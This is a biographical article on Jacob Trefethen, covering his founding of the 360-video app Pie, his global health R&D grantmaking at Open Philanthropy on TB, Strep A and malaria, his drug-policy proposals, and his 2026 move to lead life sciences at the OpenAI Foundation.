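# Jacob Trefethen: his career in funding medical research and his views on AI and medicine

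## Education, career and current post

Jacob Trefethen directs grants for medical research. Since spring 2026 he has been Head of Life Sciences and Curing Diseases at the OpenAI Foundation, which funds work in health and several other fields. The Foundation is the nonprofit parent that governs the for-profit company OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). Before that he spent seven and a half years at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He started as an analyst and finished in charge of its science programmes. Those programmes fund basic biology and global health R&D, meaning research and development of vaccines, drugs, tests and other tools against diseases that mainly harm people in poorer countries. Many of these diseases are "neglected",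 meaning they attract little research money relative to the death and illness they cause.

He came to this work from outside medicine. His degree is in philosophy, and the company he helped to start made a video app.

### Cambridge, Harvard and Pie

Trefethen took a BA at the University of Cambridge and then went to Harvard as a Henry Fellow. *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019), a set of staff introductions published by Open Philanthropy in April 2019, gives his degree subject. Later staff biographies give only "B.A.", and none lists a degree in biology or medicine.

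In August 2014, at Harvard, he met Ceci Mourkogiannis and Guillaume Sabran, who were also there on year-long fellowships. The three founded a company together. Its early history comes from *As Easy as Pie* by Matter, an accelerator that trains and backs media startups. Matter had invested in the company, so its praise for the founders is weak evidence, but the order of events is probably right. Their first product, Papero, charged readers a subscription and passed the money on as tips to the bloggers whose posts they read. The founders spent the last of their grant money on flights to the accelerator's final interview, won one of six places, and changed their product several times during the 20-week course before settling on 360-degree video. They built a working prototype in 15 days, and Trefethen told Matter he was "a big fan of constraints."

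A 360-degree video records the view in every direction, so the viewer can look around inside it. Professionals with expensive equipment had made most of these videos, but the founders wanted anyone with a phone to be able to make them. In November 2016 they launched Pie, an iPhone app for recording and sharing clips of ten seconds or less. *Mobile App ‘Pie’ Makes 360 Video More Accessible* (Fortis, 2017) described how it worked. Users could upload footage from a separate 360 camera, or attach a small one to the phone and film inside the app. Users with only a phone could make what the company called a slice by filming while turning, as for a panorama photo. Viewers moved back and forth through the slice by swiping or by turning around with the phone in hand. Pie was also a small social network, where people followed one another and added text, filters and emojis to their clips.

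The American newspaper publisher McClatchy led the company's seed round (its first substantial outside investment), and McClatchy journalists used the app to film the protests around Trump Tower after the 2016 election. By January 2017 Pie was available in more than 160 countries and had recently been the top-rated app in Egypt and Hungary, though neither Fortis nor Matter gave user numbers.

Snapchat bought the company. The price does not appear to be public, and the date is uncertain. Pie was still independent in January 2017 and had plans for an Android version. Mourkogiannis, its chief executive, has worked at Snap, Snapchat's parent company, since January 2018, according to The Org's *Ceci Mourkogiannis*. A sale in 2017 or at the very start of 2018 would fit both facts. Snap also acquired the idea of tying playback to the direction the phone points, and obtained three patents on it between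 November 2019 and December 2022. Patent Leaderboard's *Jacob Trefethen* lists Trefethen, his two co-founders and their lead engineer as inventors on all three. None of his staff biographies mentions a job at Snap, so it is unclear what he did between the sale and his next post.

### Open Philanthropy

That post began in September 2018, when Trefethen joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst. The organisation mostly gave away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who chaired it. It had close ties to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and in 2018 its staff were still separating their day-to-day operations. Its stated mission is to help others as much as it can with the resources it has, so it compares very different causes and funds those where it expects each dollar to help most. Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*,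 a job notice from after the name change, puts the organisation's total since 2014 at over $4 billion and its recommendations for 2025 alone at over $900 million.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had sorted most of its programmes into two groups. Global Catastrophic Risks dealt with pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI, among other things. Global Health and Wellbeing, where Trefethen made his career, ranged from farm animal welfare and aid policy to scientific research.

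Trefethen's first assignment, which was broader than medicine, was to work out how much society gains from innovation. In his staff introduction he asked how much new medicines and inventions improve their users' lives, and whether philanthropists could give people more reason to innovate. He invited readers with "magical answers" to write to him. He also did more immediate work on grants. Joseph Carlsmith and Kathleen Finlinson, two other research analysts who arrived in the same month, were soon studying the pace of progress in AI.

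By then Open Philanthropy already had a science programme, which had begun making research grants in 2016 under Chris Somerville and Heather Youngs. Open Philanthropy announced their recruitment in *New Team Members*. Somerville had been a professor at Berkeley, Stanford and Michigan State, and Youngs had directed a programme for faculty entrepreneurs at Berkeley. A third scientific adviser, Daniel Martin Alarcon, had just finished a doctorate in biological engineering. Trefethen, who later took charge of the programme, did not share its founders' background in university science.

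It is not clear exactly when Trefethen moved from general research to the science team, or when he received each promotion, but dated pages show which titles he held by certain dates. The earliest after 2019 is Open Philanthropy's *Program Officer, Global Health R&D*, a job notice with a deadline of 10 September 2022. It lists Trefethen as Senior Program Officer on a science team of four, alongside Somerville, Youngs and a more junior colleague, Alex Bowles. Program officers at Open Philanthropy have a good deal of freedom to set a strategy for an area, find and investigate grants that fit it, and follow up on the results. The notice was for officers to lead a planned expansion of global health R&D into new diseases and later-stage clinical trials. Applicants did not need grantmaking experience or, strictly, an advanced degree in a relevant field, which suggests that Trefethen's route into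 the job was less unusual there than it would have been at most medical funders.

At some point between September 2022 and April 2024, Trefethen went from being a colleague of Somerville and Youngs to overseeing the work they had started. Both are still program directors at the fund. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy described him on its staff page as overseeing its "science and science policy programs". The host of the podcast *Hear This Idea* introduced him in the same terms in the episode *Jacob Trefethen on Global Health R&D*, where Trefethen gave his title as program director. He said he and half a dozen colleagues gave away about $100 million a year to biomedical science, with a tilt towards work that might help people outside the United States.

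The "science policy" half of that description covered grants concerned with the rules and institutions that govern research, such as how governments fund it and how regulators approve its products, rather than grants that pay for a laboratory or a trial. This part of the job seems to have gone to another team in 2025. In March of that year Open Philanthropy merged its Innovation Policy programme, which aimed to speed up scientific and technological progress, into a larger one named Abundance and Growth. By November his staff page referred only to "science programs". The two changes are probably connected, though no public statement links them. One sign of a connection is that the Open Philanthropy employee whom the press quoted on science policy in 2025 was Matt Clancy, a senior program officer in Abundance and Growth.

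Trefethen was still a program director in the autumn of 2025, when Open Philanthropy called him that in a newsletter about its staff's recent work, including a series on his podcast. By 18 November, Coefficient Giving's *Jacob Trefethen* listed him as Managing Director, Global Health and Wellbeing. The promotion came within a few weeks of the organisation's change of name from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving, and perhaps along with it. According to the description under his new title, he oversaw the science programmes, a narrower role than the title suggests, since Global Health and Wellbeing also included animal welfare and aid policy. He had held the post for about four months when news came that he was leaving.

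### The OpenAI Foundation

On 24 March 2026, Bret Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Trefethen would lead the Foundation's work on life sciences and curing diseases. OpenAI had reorganised its finances the previous autumn, which gave the Foundation access to far more money than before. The Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience (preparing society for the problems that AI brings) and community programmes. That minimum was slightly more than Coefficient Giving recommended for all its causes in 2025. The Foundation had earlier committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience together. Taylor did not say how much of the first year's money would go to Trefethen's programme.

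Much of the organisation he joined was new. The same announcement introduced Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, as head of AI resilience, along with a chief financial officer and a director of operations, and the board was still looking for an executive director. The programme had just changed its name from Health and Curing Diseases, to stress biology and medical research. The Foundation advertised in *Chief of Staff, Life Sciences and Curing Diseases* for someone to work directly with the programme's new head while it built up the team.

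Taylor introduced Trefethen as the man who, at Coefficient Giving, "oversaw more than $500 million in grantmaking to science and health". Taylor gave no breakdown, and the figure is hard to reach by counting only the years when Trefethen was clearly in charge. In September 2022 he was one of four people on the science team. At the $100 million a year he mentioned on *Hear This Idea*, the three and a half years from then until March 2026 come to about $350 million. The fund's own total also makes the figure hard to reach, because it covers a longer period. As of October 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Science and Global Health R&D* page listed more than 380 grants worth over $550 million, along with over $100 million in social investments, which it makes for their public benefit. That count seems to go back to 2016, two years before Trefethen arrived, and it also includes some months after he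 left.

So Taylor was probably counting grants made before Trefethen ran the programmes, or money outside the fund's grant total, such as the policy grants and social investments. Either would be a normal way to describe a manager's portfolio, but the $500 million is better evidence of the size of the operation he came to run than of how much money he personally allocated.

Coefficient Giving seems to have taken several months to replace Trefethen. Anna Bershteyn, a researcher at New York University's medical school who has worked on HIV, is now Managing Director for Science and Global Health R&D. Coefficient Giving announced her arrival in the same newsletter as that of Amanda Glassman, another managing director. It had already made Glassman's hiring public on 2 September in *Introducing the New Leader of Our Work on Global Health and Development* (2026), so the news of Bershteyn's appointment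 came around September 2026, roughly half a year after Taylor's announcement. Bershteyn's title refers only to the science fund, so it describes what Trefethen did in practice better than his own last title did.

Trefethen was at work in the new post within weeks. In April 2026, his *AI for Alzheimer's* introduced the Foundation's first science programme, with more than $100 million in grants planned for that month. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced a second programme on 15 September. There is no sign that he has changed post since.

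## How his team chose and funded research at Open Philanthropy

Trefethen's programme paid for research that drug companies had little financial reason to fund themselves. On Hear This Idea in 2024, he explained why by comparing the prices of two vaccines. A dose of the vaccine against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, cost American insurers about $280. A dose of the malaria vaccine that African countries were then introducing cost $3.90, which people in global health considered expensive. A company selling at the American price can recover the cost of its failures as well as its successes, but at $3.90 it may not recover the cost of one large trial. Trefethen thought that an adult tuberculosis (TB) vaccine would already exist if TB were as common in the United States and Britain as in India and South Africa.

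Gavi, an international alliance funded mainly by the aid budgets of rich countries, helps poorer countries pay for vaccines, but Trefethen thinks the sales it offers are too small to support much research. According to the figures he used, the world spends about $4 billion a year on research and development for neglected diseases, while a single large drug company can spend $10 billion a year on its own research. Around 40% of the $4 billion comes from the US National Institutes of Health and another 15 to 20% from the Gates Foundation. Nonprofits called product development partnerships develop some of the drugs and vaccines that companies will not, usually with budgets of $30 million to $100 million a year.

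### From disease burden to a grant

The team started with the burden of each disease, meaning the death and illness it causes. Trefethen relied on the Global Burden of Disease study, which gives figures for every disease and region, and checked them against estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO). He found both shaky, with many numbers extrapolated from very few studies. He thought the widely published claim that a quarter of humanity has latent TB was "probably false" and put the number in the hundreds of millions. The Global Burden of Disease study places perhaps 40% of deaths from Strep A, the bacterium that causes strep throat, in India. Some Indian cardiologists told him that was too high, while doctors in Uganda suspected their own country's figure was too low.

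The team next made a rough estimate of what a particular grant might achieve. In *Day in the Life*, Bowles (2024), who reported to Trefethen, described doing this for a new type of malaria vaccine. Bowles estimated the project's chance of success, how well the vaccine would work and how much sooner it would arrive with Open Philanthropy's money.

An example with invented numbers shows how these estimates combine. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a vaccine would prevent half of those deaths. If the project has a one in ten chance of working, and the grant would bring the vaccine forward by one year, the expected gain is 5,000 lives. For a $2 million grant, that comes to $400 a life. A real estimate would also have to count the cost of later trials and of delivering the vaccine. Halving the chance of success doubles the cost per life, and if another funder would have paid anyway,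 the gain falls to nothing. The estimate also depends on the future burden of the disease, so when Bowles looked at hepatitis C vaccines, he studied how much existing treatments would shrink the disease over the coming decades. A vaccine that arrived in ten years could only prevent the cases that remained.

These calculations informed decisions, but programme officers had wide discretion. Some grants began with an interesting scientific paper and a phone call to its authors. Trefethen said a typical grant gave a university research group $1 million or $2 million over three years. The team had no TB specialist, but he argued that scientifically literate generalists could judge the evidence in a TB paper well enough.

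Open Philanthropy usually gave grants to universities and nonprofits, while companies more often received investments. It made two investments totalling about $6 million in Kainomyx, a company developing malaria drugs. Its investments in companies working on stroke and artery disease, which are not neglected diseases, came from the programme's other half, general biomedical science.

### Budgets, bed nets and GiveWell

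In 2022 the science programme was spending about $50 million a year, roughly half of it on global health R&D. Open Philanthropy planned to raise global health spending alone to more than $100 million a year "in the next few years", and to commit to the area for five years before a full review. The expansion began in 2023. In 2024 Trefethen described spending of $100 million a year, but this included general biomedical science. The whole budget had therefore doubled, while global health spending had probably not yet reached its target.

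Trefethen said Open Philanthropy expanded its research funding because the best unfunded research seemed likely to help more people per dollar than further spending on the most cost-effective public health programmes. It could have spent the same money on bed nets, which protect sleepers from malaria-carrying mosquitoes and have strong evidence behind them. He cautioned that most of the team's grants would lead to scientific papers but no product. Many of the rest would take 10 to 15 years to improve anyone's health, and some more than 20, whereas a net distributed today probably protects a child within two years. The case for research is therefore weaker for anyone who expects the world to change radically in the next decade. He also did not know whether the case would hold at $200 million or $1 billion a year, since nobody on his team had tried spending that much.

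This comparison is hard for outsiders to check. Estimates for bed nets draw on trial results and death rates, but estimates for a research portfolio depend on a few rare successes and on guesses about how long those would have taken without the funding. Trefethen was open about this and described colleagues arguing over which values to use.

Individual donors who want to fund bed nets can follow GiveWell, which recommends a handful of charities. Trefethen did not rule out a GiveWell for research, but he expected it to disappoint many of the same donors. A charity that hands out nets can do much the same thing next year with more money. A laboratory depends on the time of one lead scientist and usually a small group of students and researchers, so each extra dollar soon achieves less. An evaluator would therefore need a long list of small recipients, and would have to keep revising it as new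 discoveries changed the best opportunities. Large clinical trials are an exception because they can use tens of millions of dollars quickly.

### Tuberculosis and the M72 trial

The largest of these trials is testing M72, a TB vaccine for adolescents and adults. The only TB vaccine in use, BCG, dates from 1921 and gives adults little protection against TB of the lungs. TB kills more people than any other infectious disease, about 1.23 million in 2024, according to Gates MRI's *Gates Medical Research Institute and the Serum Institute of India Reach Agreement* (2026).

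M72 was tested in 3,575 infected adults in a phase 2b trial, a mid-sized test of whether a vaccine works. Over three years, vaccinated people developed about half as many cases of lung disease as those who received a placebo. The Gates Foundation and the British charity Wellcome then committed $550 million to a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. Trefethen called the commitment one of the biggest grants ever made in global health R&D.

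He used the trial to explain why TB vaccines cost so much to test. South Africa has one of the world's highest rates of TB of the lungs, but that is still only about 400 cases per 100,000 people a year. If investigators there gave 10,000 people a placebo and another 10,000 a vaccine with 50% efficacy, they would expect about 40 cases in the placebo group and 20 in the vaccine group after a year. Chance can move either number by several cases, so the results would be consistent with a true efficacy anywhere from roughly 15% to 70%. In a trial of 2,000 people, the expected numbers would be four and two, too few to support any conclusion. Strep throat is so common that Trefethen thought 1,000 people might be enough to test a vaccine against it.

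The trial's planners, Dagnew, Noble and colleagues, reached a similar size with a more careful calculation. In *Design and feasibility considerations for a phase 3 efficacy trial*, they simulated 18,000 people who already showed signs of TB infection on a blood test, using the same 0.4% rate, assuming a true efficacy of 55%, and allowing for dropouts. To have at least a 90% chance of showing that efficacy was above 10%, they needed 110 cases, which would take three and a half to four years. Showing that it was above 25% would take 185 cases and up to six years. A separate test in people without signs of infection would need about 134,800 participants, so the planners ruled it out. The real trial includes some uninfected people, and some with HIV, but mainly to check safety and immune response.

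The $550 million trial costs about $27,500 per participant. A company charging $3.90 a dose would have to sell around 140 million doses to earn that back, even if the vaccine cost nothing to make. At $280 a dose, it would have to sell about two million.

The trial began in March 2024 and enrolled its last participant in April 2025, at 54 sites in South Africa, Kenya, Malawi, Zambia and Indonesia. Gates MRI, the Gates-funded institute that runs it, expects results in late 2028 and would apply for approval from 2029. The Serum Institute of India has agreed to manufacture the vaccine and plans to spend more than $100 million preparing. Success is far from certain, as two other TB vaccines, VPM1002 and Immuvac, failed to show efficacy against all forms of the disease in a phase 3 trial of 12,717 people in India, CIDRAP reported in *TB vaccine candidates offer limited protection in phase 3 trial*.

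Open Philanthropy may also have helped fund M72. It gave $40 million, plus fees, to support the Gates Foundation's work on a vaccine it described only as "a new tuberculosis vaccine candidate". M72 is the most likely one, given how much the foundation was spending on it. The grant was at least 20 times the size Trefethen called typical.

The team's other TB grants were much smaller, and several funded research to fill gaps in knowledge that make vaccines hard to test. Good Ventures' *International AIDS Vaccine Initiative*, a notice from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, describes a $796,878 grant for extra sputum samples in a trial of another vaccine, MTBVAC. The samples should show whether the vaccine prevents TB that has not yet caused symptoms. Researchers disagree about how much people with symptomless TB spread the disease. One of three linked grants gave the University of Cape Town $597,557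 to test four TB proteins as possible vaccine ingredients. Open Philanthropy chose these proteins because an earlier study had linked them to people clearing the infection naturally.

In 2024 Trefethen said one of the main obstacles was that nobody knew which immune response protects people from TB. With a reliable marker, researchers could judge a vaccine from blood samples before paying for a huge trial. Researchers have since found a possible marker in the M72 phase 2b data. Treatment Action Group's *Research Round Up*, published in December 2026, reported that people with more of one type of antibody against the vaccine's protein six months into the trial had a lower risk of TB. The finding surprised researchers, who had expected T cells, a different part of the immune system, to matter more. Other studies still have to confirm it.

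### Strep A

Trefethen called the Strep A vaccine "one of my pet obsessions". The infection usually causes no more than a sore throat, but after repeated infections the immune system can start attacking the heart valves. He estimated that this condition, rheumatic heart disease, kills perhaps 300,000 people a year. Strep A also kills by invading the blood and tissues. Open Philanthropy put total deaths from Strep A at about 500,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving (2026) put them at more than 600,000.

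No Strep A vaccine exists. Trefethen thought one would be harder to make than a COVID-19 vaccine but probably easier than one for TB. He thought the field was so small because antibiotics had removed most of the danger in rich countries and because the US drug regulator had in effect blocked human tests of the vaccines from the 1970s until 2006. He believed the ban discouraged researchers even after it ended. Testing should be cheap because sore throats are common, but a vaccine that prevents sore throats might not protect the people who would go on to develop heart disease.

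The team's main early grant was $5.3 million to the Telethon Kids Institute in Australia for a phase 1 trial, a small first test in people. Good Ventures' *Telethon Kids Institute (University of Western Australia)* dates the award to November 2020. Trefethen had been at Open Philanthropy for two years by then, but Open Philanthropy names his colleagues Heather Youngs and Chris Somerville as the investigators. A further $3.6 million went to a research consortium called SAVAC. Two later grants, announced in Good Ventures' *The University of Queensland in America* and *University of Dundee*, totaled about $3 million. One paid for primate tests of ingredients that strengthen the immune response to a vaccine. The other paid for work to produce larger amounts of a sugar from the bacterium's surface, which could be used in a vaccine.

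These four grants total about $12 million. In 2024 Trefethen counted about eight candidate vaccines, most not yet tested in people. He was encouraged that Joshua Osowicki and others in Australia had developed a way to test vaccines by giving volunteers strep throat and then curing it.

The big increase in money came just after he left, when Coefficient Giving launched a Strep A Vaccine Fund in May 2026 with just over $140 million towards a goal of $200 million. Some of the preparation probably took place while he was there. The fund hopes to have at least one vaccine ready for a phase 3 trial by 2031, about a decade after the Telethon grant (Global Health NOW, 2026).

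### Malaria

Somerville and Youngs also led the team's best-known malaria funding. They read a paper by researchers at icipe, an insect research centre in Kenya, about *Microsporidia* MB, a microbe that lives in mosquitoes and seems to stop them from passing on the malaria parasite. They contacted the researchers and recommended a grant of $2.2 million in 2020. A second grant of about $3 million, described in icipe's *New grant for malaria transmission blocking research*, funded work on whether the microbe could be a practical tool. Open Philanthropy gave another $3.2 million to Steven Sinkins at the University of Glasgow. Two further awards, listed in Good Ventures' *The University of Glasgow* and *ANTI-VeC*, brought the total to about $11.4 million. The Gates Foundation added $2 million in 2021.

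The laboratory results are good so far. *Five Highlights From Our Scientific Research Portfolio* (Budiman, 2024) reported that the microbe passes between mosquitoes when they mate and from females to their eggs, and that infected mosquitoes are much less likely to carry malaria. The microbe does not appear to harm the mosquitoes, so it could spread without constant releases. Nobody had yet shown that it reduces malaria in people.

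The team also supported gene drives, again alongside the Gates Foundation. A gene drive is an edit to a mosquito's DNA that nearly all of its offspring inherit, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. An edit that stopped mosquitoes from carrying the parasite could therefore spread through a whole population within tens of generations. Trefethen noted that nobody had tried this in the wild and that it raised ecological questions. He did not say how much the team spent on it.

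He was also enthusiastic about monoclonal antibodies, which are copies of a single effective antibody made in bulk. Current malaria vaccines take up to four doses, while one injection of antibodies might protect a child immediately and for a whole malaria season. An early study had found about 88% protection, but with a very high dose given into a vein. Trefethen thought the cost could fall far enough for use in Africa, though he called his view of the economics "underinformed" and mentioned no grant by his team in this area.

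One malaria product the team supported, the R21 vaccine, is already in use. Trefethen's colleague Katharine Collins designed it as a doctoral student, before she joined Open Philanthropy. The Serum Institute of India paid for most of the phase 3 trial, and Open Philanthropy helped five African research institutions pay for extras such as transport, power supplies and COVID-19 precautions. One of them, a Kenyan programme, received $472,016. The trial succeeded, the WHO recommended the vaccine, and Côte d'Ivoire gave the first routine doses in July 2024. Open Philanthropy's money may have kept the trial on schedule during the pandemic, but it covered only a small part of the cost.

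### Diagnostics, protein design and nutrition

The team's biggest commitment in diagnostics was to Sherlock Biosciences, which was developing a cheap test to identify any human virus in a patient's sample. The team committed up to $17.5 million over five years, plus an investment. It also made smaller investments in VenomAid ($990,208), for tests that show which species of snake has bitten someone, and OliLux ($400,000), for detecting TB. Somerville and Youngs investigated the Sherlock and OliLux deals.

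They also handled a $6.5 million investment in Icosavax, a vaccine company founded by David Baker and Neil King of the University of Washington. Baker and King were already receiving Open Philanthropy grants to design proteins by computer and build a flu vaccine that would work against many strains. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Open Philanthropy presented as a success for its policy of funding risky research with large possible benefits. The prize is weak evidence for that policy because Baker had designed an entirely new protein by 2003, 13 years before Open Philanthropy made its first science grants, and was a leading figure in the field long before the prize. The flu vaccine, which was still in development, would be a better test.

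A nutrition project has come closer to changing what patients receive. Mark Manary of Washington University in St. Louis ran a trial in Malawi of the food paste that aid agencies give to severely malnourished children. More than four million children receive the paste each year. A version with more omega-3 fat improved the children's cognitive scores, and UNICEF, the main buyer, changed its requirements partly as a result, according to Budiman. Manufacturers had not yet switched to the new recipe at the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy's grants to Manary began in 2016, before Trefethen's time.

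## Policy proposals, blog and podcast

Trefethen started a blog in early 2024. Its first post listed ten health technologies that he thought probably would not exist in five years without a concerted effort. His team was already funding work on several of them: a TB vaccine for adults, a Strep A vaccine and "bugs" that stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria. The list also included malaria antibodies, vaccines against syphilis and hepatitis C, and a single test to tell apart the common causes of fever.

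The forecast runs to early 2029 and is hard to score because it is conditional. If one of the ten products appears by then, either Trefethen was too pessimistic or somebody made the effort he was asking for. If none appears, he deserves little credit, because new vaccines often take more than a decade. The list is more useful as an agenda, based on the claim that these products are achievable and that too few people are working on them.

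That claim is weaker for some items, such as syphilis, where even the basic biology was poorly understood. Trefethen recalled on Hear This Idea that until about 2016 scientists had sequenced only around 30 genomes of the bacterium. Without knowing how the bacterium's surface varied between countries, a vaccine designer could have picked the wrong target.

One item proved wrong within months. It concerned a cheap 15-minute home test that could show whether someone had COVID-19, flu or strep throat, which matters because only strep throat calls for antibiotics. Readers pointed out that tests meeting his definition were already on sale in some European countries, and he offered "a little mea culpa". The American product he knew of was single-use, cost $50 and covered only flu and COVID-19. He still wanted versions for other needs, such as a test that could distinguish dengue, malaria and typhoid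 in a Brazilian clinic.

The adult TB vaccine, M72, has progressed the most since then but will almost certainly miss 2029. In Metaculus' *Frontiers in Disease Prevention* (2026), which Coefficient Giving commissioned, 15 professional forecasters gave a median licensing date of February 2032 and a 28% chance that a licence would take until 2040 or later. A licence would not guarantee supply, because M72 needs an ingredient that the drug company GSK also uses in its $4 billion-a-year shingles vaccine. GSK has declined to spend the roughly $200 million needed to make enough for both. The forecasters therefore gave a 34% chance that fewer than 200,000 people would have had the vaccine by 2040.

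Work on a strep A vaccine has more funding than it had in 2024, but even Coefficient Giving's new fund does not aim for a finished vaccine by 2029. For gene-drive mosquitoes, one version of the "bugs" idea, the same forecasters expected a first release in April 2036. They thought the technology was nearly ready but political obstacles remained, since a regulator who approves a release risks their career and gains little if it works.

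### Bigger prizes for neglected drugs

Tom Kalil, a former White House science adviser, read the list and asked how to make the technologies happen. Ashish Jha, another former White House adviser, replied that society could choose to make them but was not organised to do so. Jha's model was Operation Warp Speed, the American campaign that helped produce COVID-19 vaccines in about a year.

Trefethen thought Warp Speed was a "very different case with real lessons". Nobody can draw that much public attention to hepatitis C, but funders can copy the practice of backing several vaccines that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If three Strep A candidates each have an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. If all three depend on the same doubtful ingredient, that chance could be as low as 20%.

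He gave a fuller answer in *10 U.S. policy ideas for 10 lifesaving technologies* (2024), the first part of which covered five ideas. Each idea had to help at least one of the ten technologies soon and move towards a world where sick people have more options. He wrote in a personal capacity and warned that several ideas were probably "bad for reasons I don't understand", because he had never worked in government.

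One group of ideas builds on the priority review voucher, which the economist David Ridley of Duke University helped to devise and Congress adopted in 2007. A company receives a voucher when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approves its product against a listed tropical disease. The voucher cuts the FDA's target time for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. The company can use it or sell it, and a large drug company will pay for four extra months of sales under patent. A voucher cost roughly $100 million in 2024. At that price, it is worth buying for any drug that would earn more than $25 million a month in profit, ignoring the risk that the FDA rejects the drug.

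The scheme costs taxpayers nothing, and Trefethen advised academics and small biotech companies to look at it. He also described two flaws. A company can collect its voucher and never sell the drug in the countries that need it. It can also split one disease into two on paper and claim a voucher for having the first drug for the second. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported proposals to fix the first flaw by requiring companies to present an access plan and prove they followed it. It also reported calls to limit the growing number of vouchers, since each new one makes the others less valuable. Congress has extended vouchers to other fields, including rare childhood diseases, but it set an end date for the childhood disease programme and not for the tropical disease one.

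Trefethen's main complaint was that the prize is too small. A company that got a TB vaccine approved would win about $100 million, less than a fifth of the cost of the M72 trial. He asked Congress to consider a second kind of voucher, which would extend a drug's monopoly instead of speeding up its review. He estimated that it could be worth five to ten times as much, because the buyer could apply it to a drug already on the market with known sales, and because Congress could set the extension at one month, six months or a year.

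Duke-Margolis, a health policy centre at Duke University, had made a similar case in 2022. It pointed out that a successful new drug costs more than $1 billion to develop, about ten times the value of a priority review voucher.

Patients and insurers would fund the larger prize, because they would wait longer for cheap generic copies of whichever drug the buyer chose. Trefethen raised this objection himself, giving the example of uninsured people who pay for their own diabetes medicine, and left it to Congress to weigh the tradeoff. The objection is serious because the sickest customers of an unrelated drug would be paying for TB research, and a direct government prize could spread the same cost across all taxpayers.

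### Sharing reviews and signalling demand

After the FDA approves a drug for a tropical disease, regulators in the countries where people catch the disease must also approve it. The FDA publishes its reviews, which often run to 200 pages, but blacks out trade secrets such as manufacturing details. Trefethen gave the example of fexinidazole, a treatment for sleeping sickness. More than half of reported cases are in the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose regulator would find passages blacked out as early as page 3.

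European regulators have a separate track for products that people will mostly use outside Europe. They involve regulators from the countries where the products will be used in the review, and share their documents with the WHO team that vets products for UN buyers. Trefethen wanted the FDA to create a similar track and send its assessments, with few or no redactions, to the WHO team, which would pass them on to national regulators. He thought this could make some drugs available several years sooner. It would also partly fix the first flaw in the vouchers, because FDA approval would lead more quickly to approval in the countries where the patients are.

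Companies might object to sharing their secrets with dozens of governments. Trefethen answered that delay also loses them sales in their main markets, and that the governments could sign confidentiality agreements. For drugs in general, he wanted the FDA to sign more such agreements and to include trade secrets in them. He considered that proposal watered down and was "sort of annoyed" that nobody attacked him for being timid. In the bolder version, which he did not recommend, any company selling a drug in the United States would keep its patent but let the FDA tell the public how it makes the drug.

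Trefethen also proposed an earlier role for the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive each vaccine. The committee normally takes up a vaccine when it is close to approval or has just been approved. Trefethen wanted its working groups to start years earlier and describe the vaccine they would recommend, including how well it would have to work, in how many doses and for whom. Developers of a hepatitis C vaccine could then design their trials to meet that standard and show investors that the vaccine would have a market.

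Such a signal costs almost nothing, but its value depends on how much developers trust the committee to stand by it. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of the committee's members. A company that had planned a ten-year programme around the old committee's advice would no longer have known whether that advice still held.

### PEPFAR and other foreign aid

Trefethen put funding for two international buyers at the top of his list. Gavi buys vaccines, and the Global Fund buys products against HIV, TB and malaria. Most of the ten technologies would need one or the other as a customer. Malaria vaccines had finally arrived, but Gavi had commented that money, rather than supply, was becoming the limit on their use, which alarmed him. He also asked for hundreds of millions of dollars for the Fogarty International Center, the part of the National Institutes of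 Health that trains scientists from poorer countries. Its budget was about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the institutes' total.

Trefethen thought PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad, needed predictability more than new money. President George W. Bush started it in 2003. Congress had usually renewed it for five years at a time, but in 2024 extended it for only one, with a flat budget. Trefethen had once worked at a four-person organisation that began holding "serious meetings" when it had only a year of funding ahead. PEPFAR supported thousands of staff and patients who had few alternatives, so he expected managers facing the same uncertainty to avoid starting anything new. The programme had also strengthened many of the clinics that test TB vaccines.

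On Hear This Idea he said it was "spooky" to make people wonder whether the United States would pull back, though he thought it "probably" would not. In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze nearly all foreign aid, including PEPFAR. Waivers soon allowed HIV treatment to resume but excluded most prevention work, and by July the administration had closed USAID, the agency that had delivered much of PEPFAR. In June Kennedy said the United States would give Gavi no more money until it changed its approach to vaccine safety.

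Trefethen identified the danger correctly but misjudged how likely it was. The five-year renewal he proposed would have protected the programme better from an inattentive Congress than from a hostile president. It might not have helped much, because the freeze stopped money that Congress had already approved.

His proposals drew few published responses. Kalil and Javier Guzman, another health policy specialist, commented on the policy post before it was published. *Effective Vaccines for Global Health Challenges*, an entry in an online database of research gaps, recommends the footnotes to his original list of ten technologies. That suggests some readers used the list to look for projects, but it is weak evidence that his proposals influenced policy.

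### Vigilante accountability projects

Some years before these posts, Trefethen had written, partly for fun, about what he called vigilante accountability projects, in which an outsider picks a large institution, works out how it really makes decisions and publishes an opinionated account. The account is meant to improve the institution, and its intended readers include staff, who can use it to win arguments at work. He admired Matt Faherty's long study of the National Institutes of Health, written for the organisation New Science.

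Gavi was his favourite candidate. Its choice of vaccines affects millions of children, but he thought Gavi was so boring that almost nobody outside it, and perhaps not everyone inside, knew how it chose. Much of the evidence is public, in regulatory filings and company documents that few people read. To get through them, he imagined being a historian a century or two from now puzzling over a strange artefact, then talked to one or two people who had produced such documents. He said he would stop this work if people arguing about the FDA knew what it did.

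He had a more pointed version for journalists. For each simple, easily copied drug that a company had launched in the United States, they could check whether the company had ever sold it in middle-income countries. If it had not after a few years, he thought, the company should at least stop defending its patents there.

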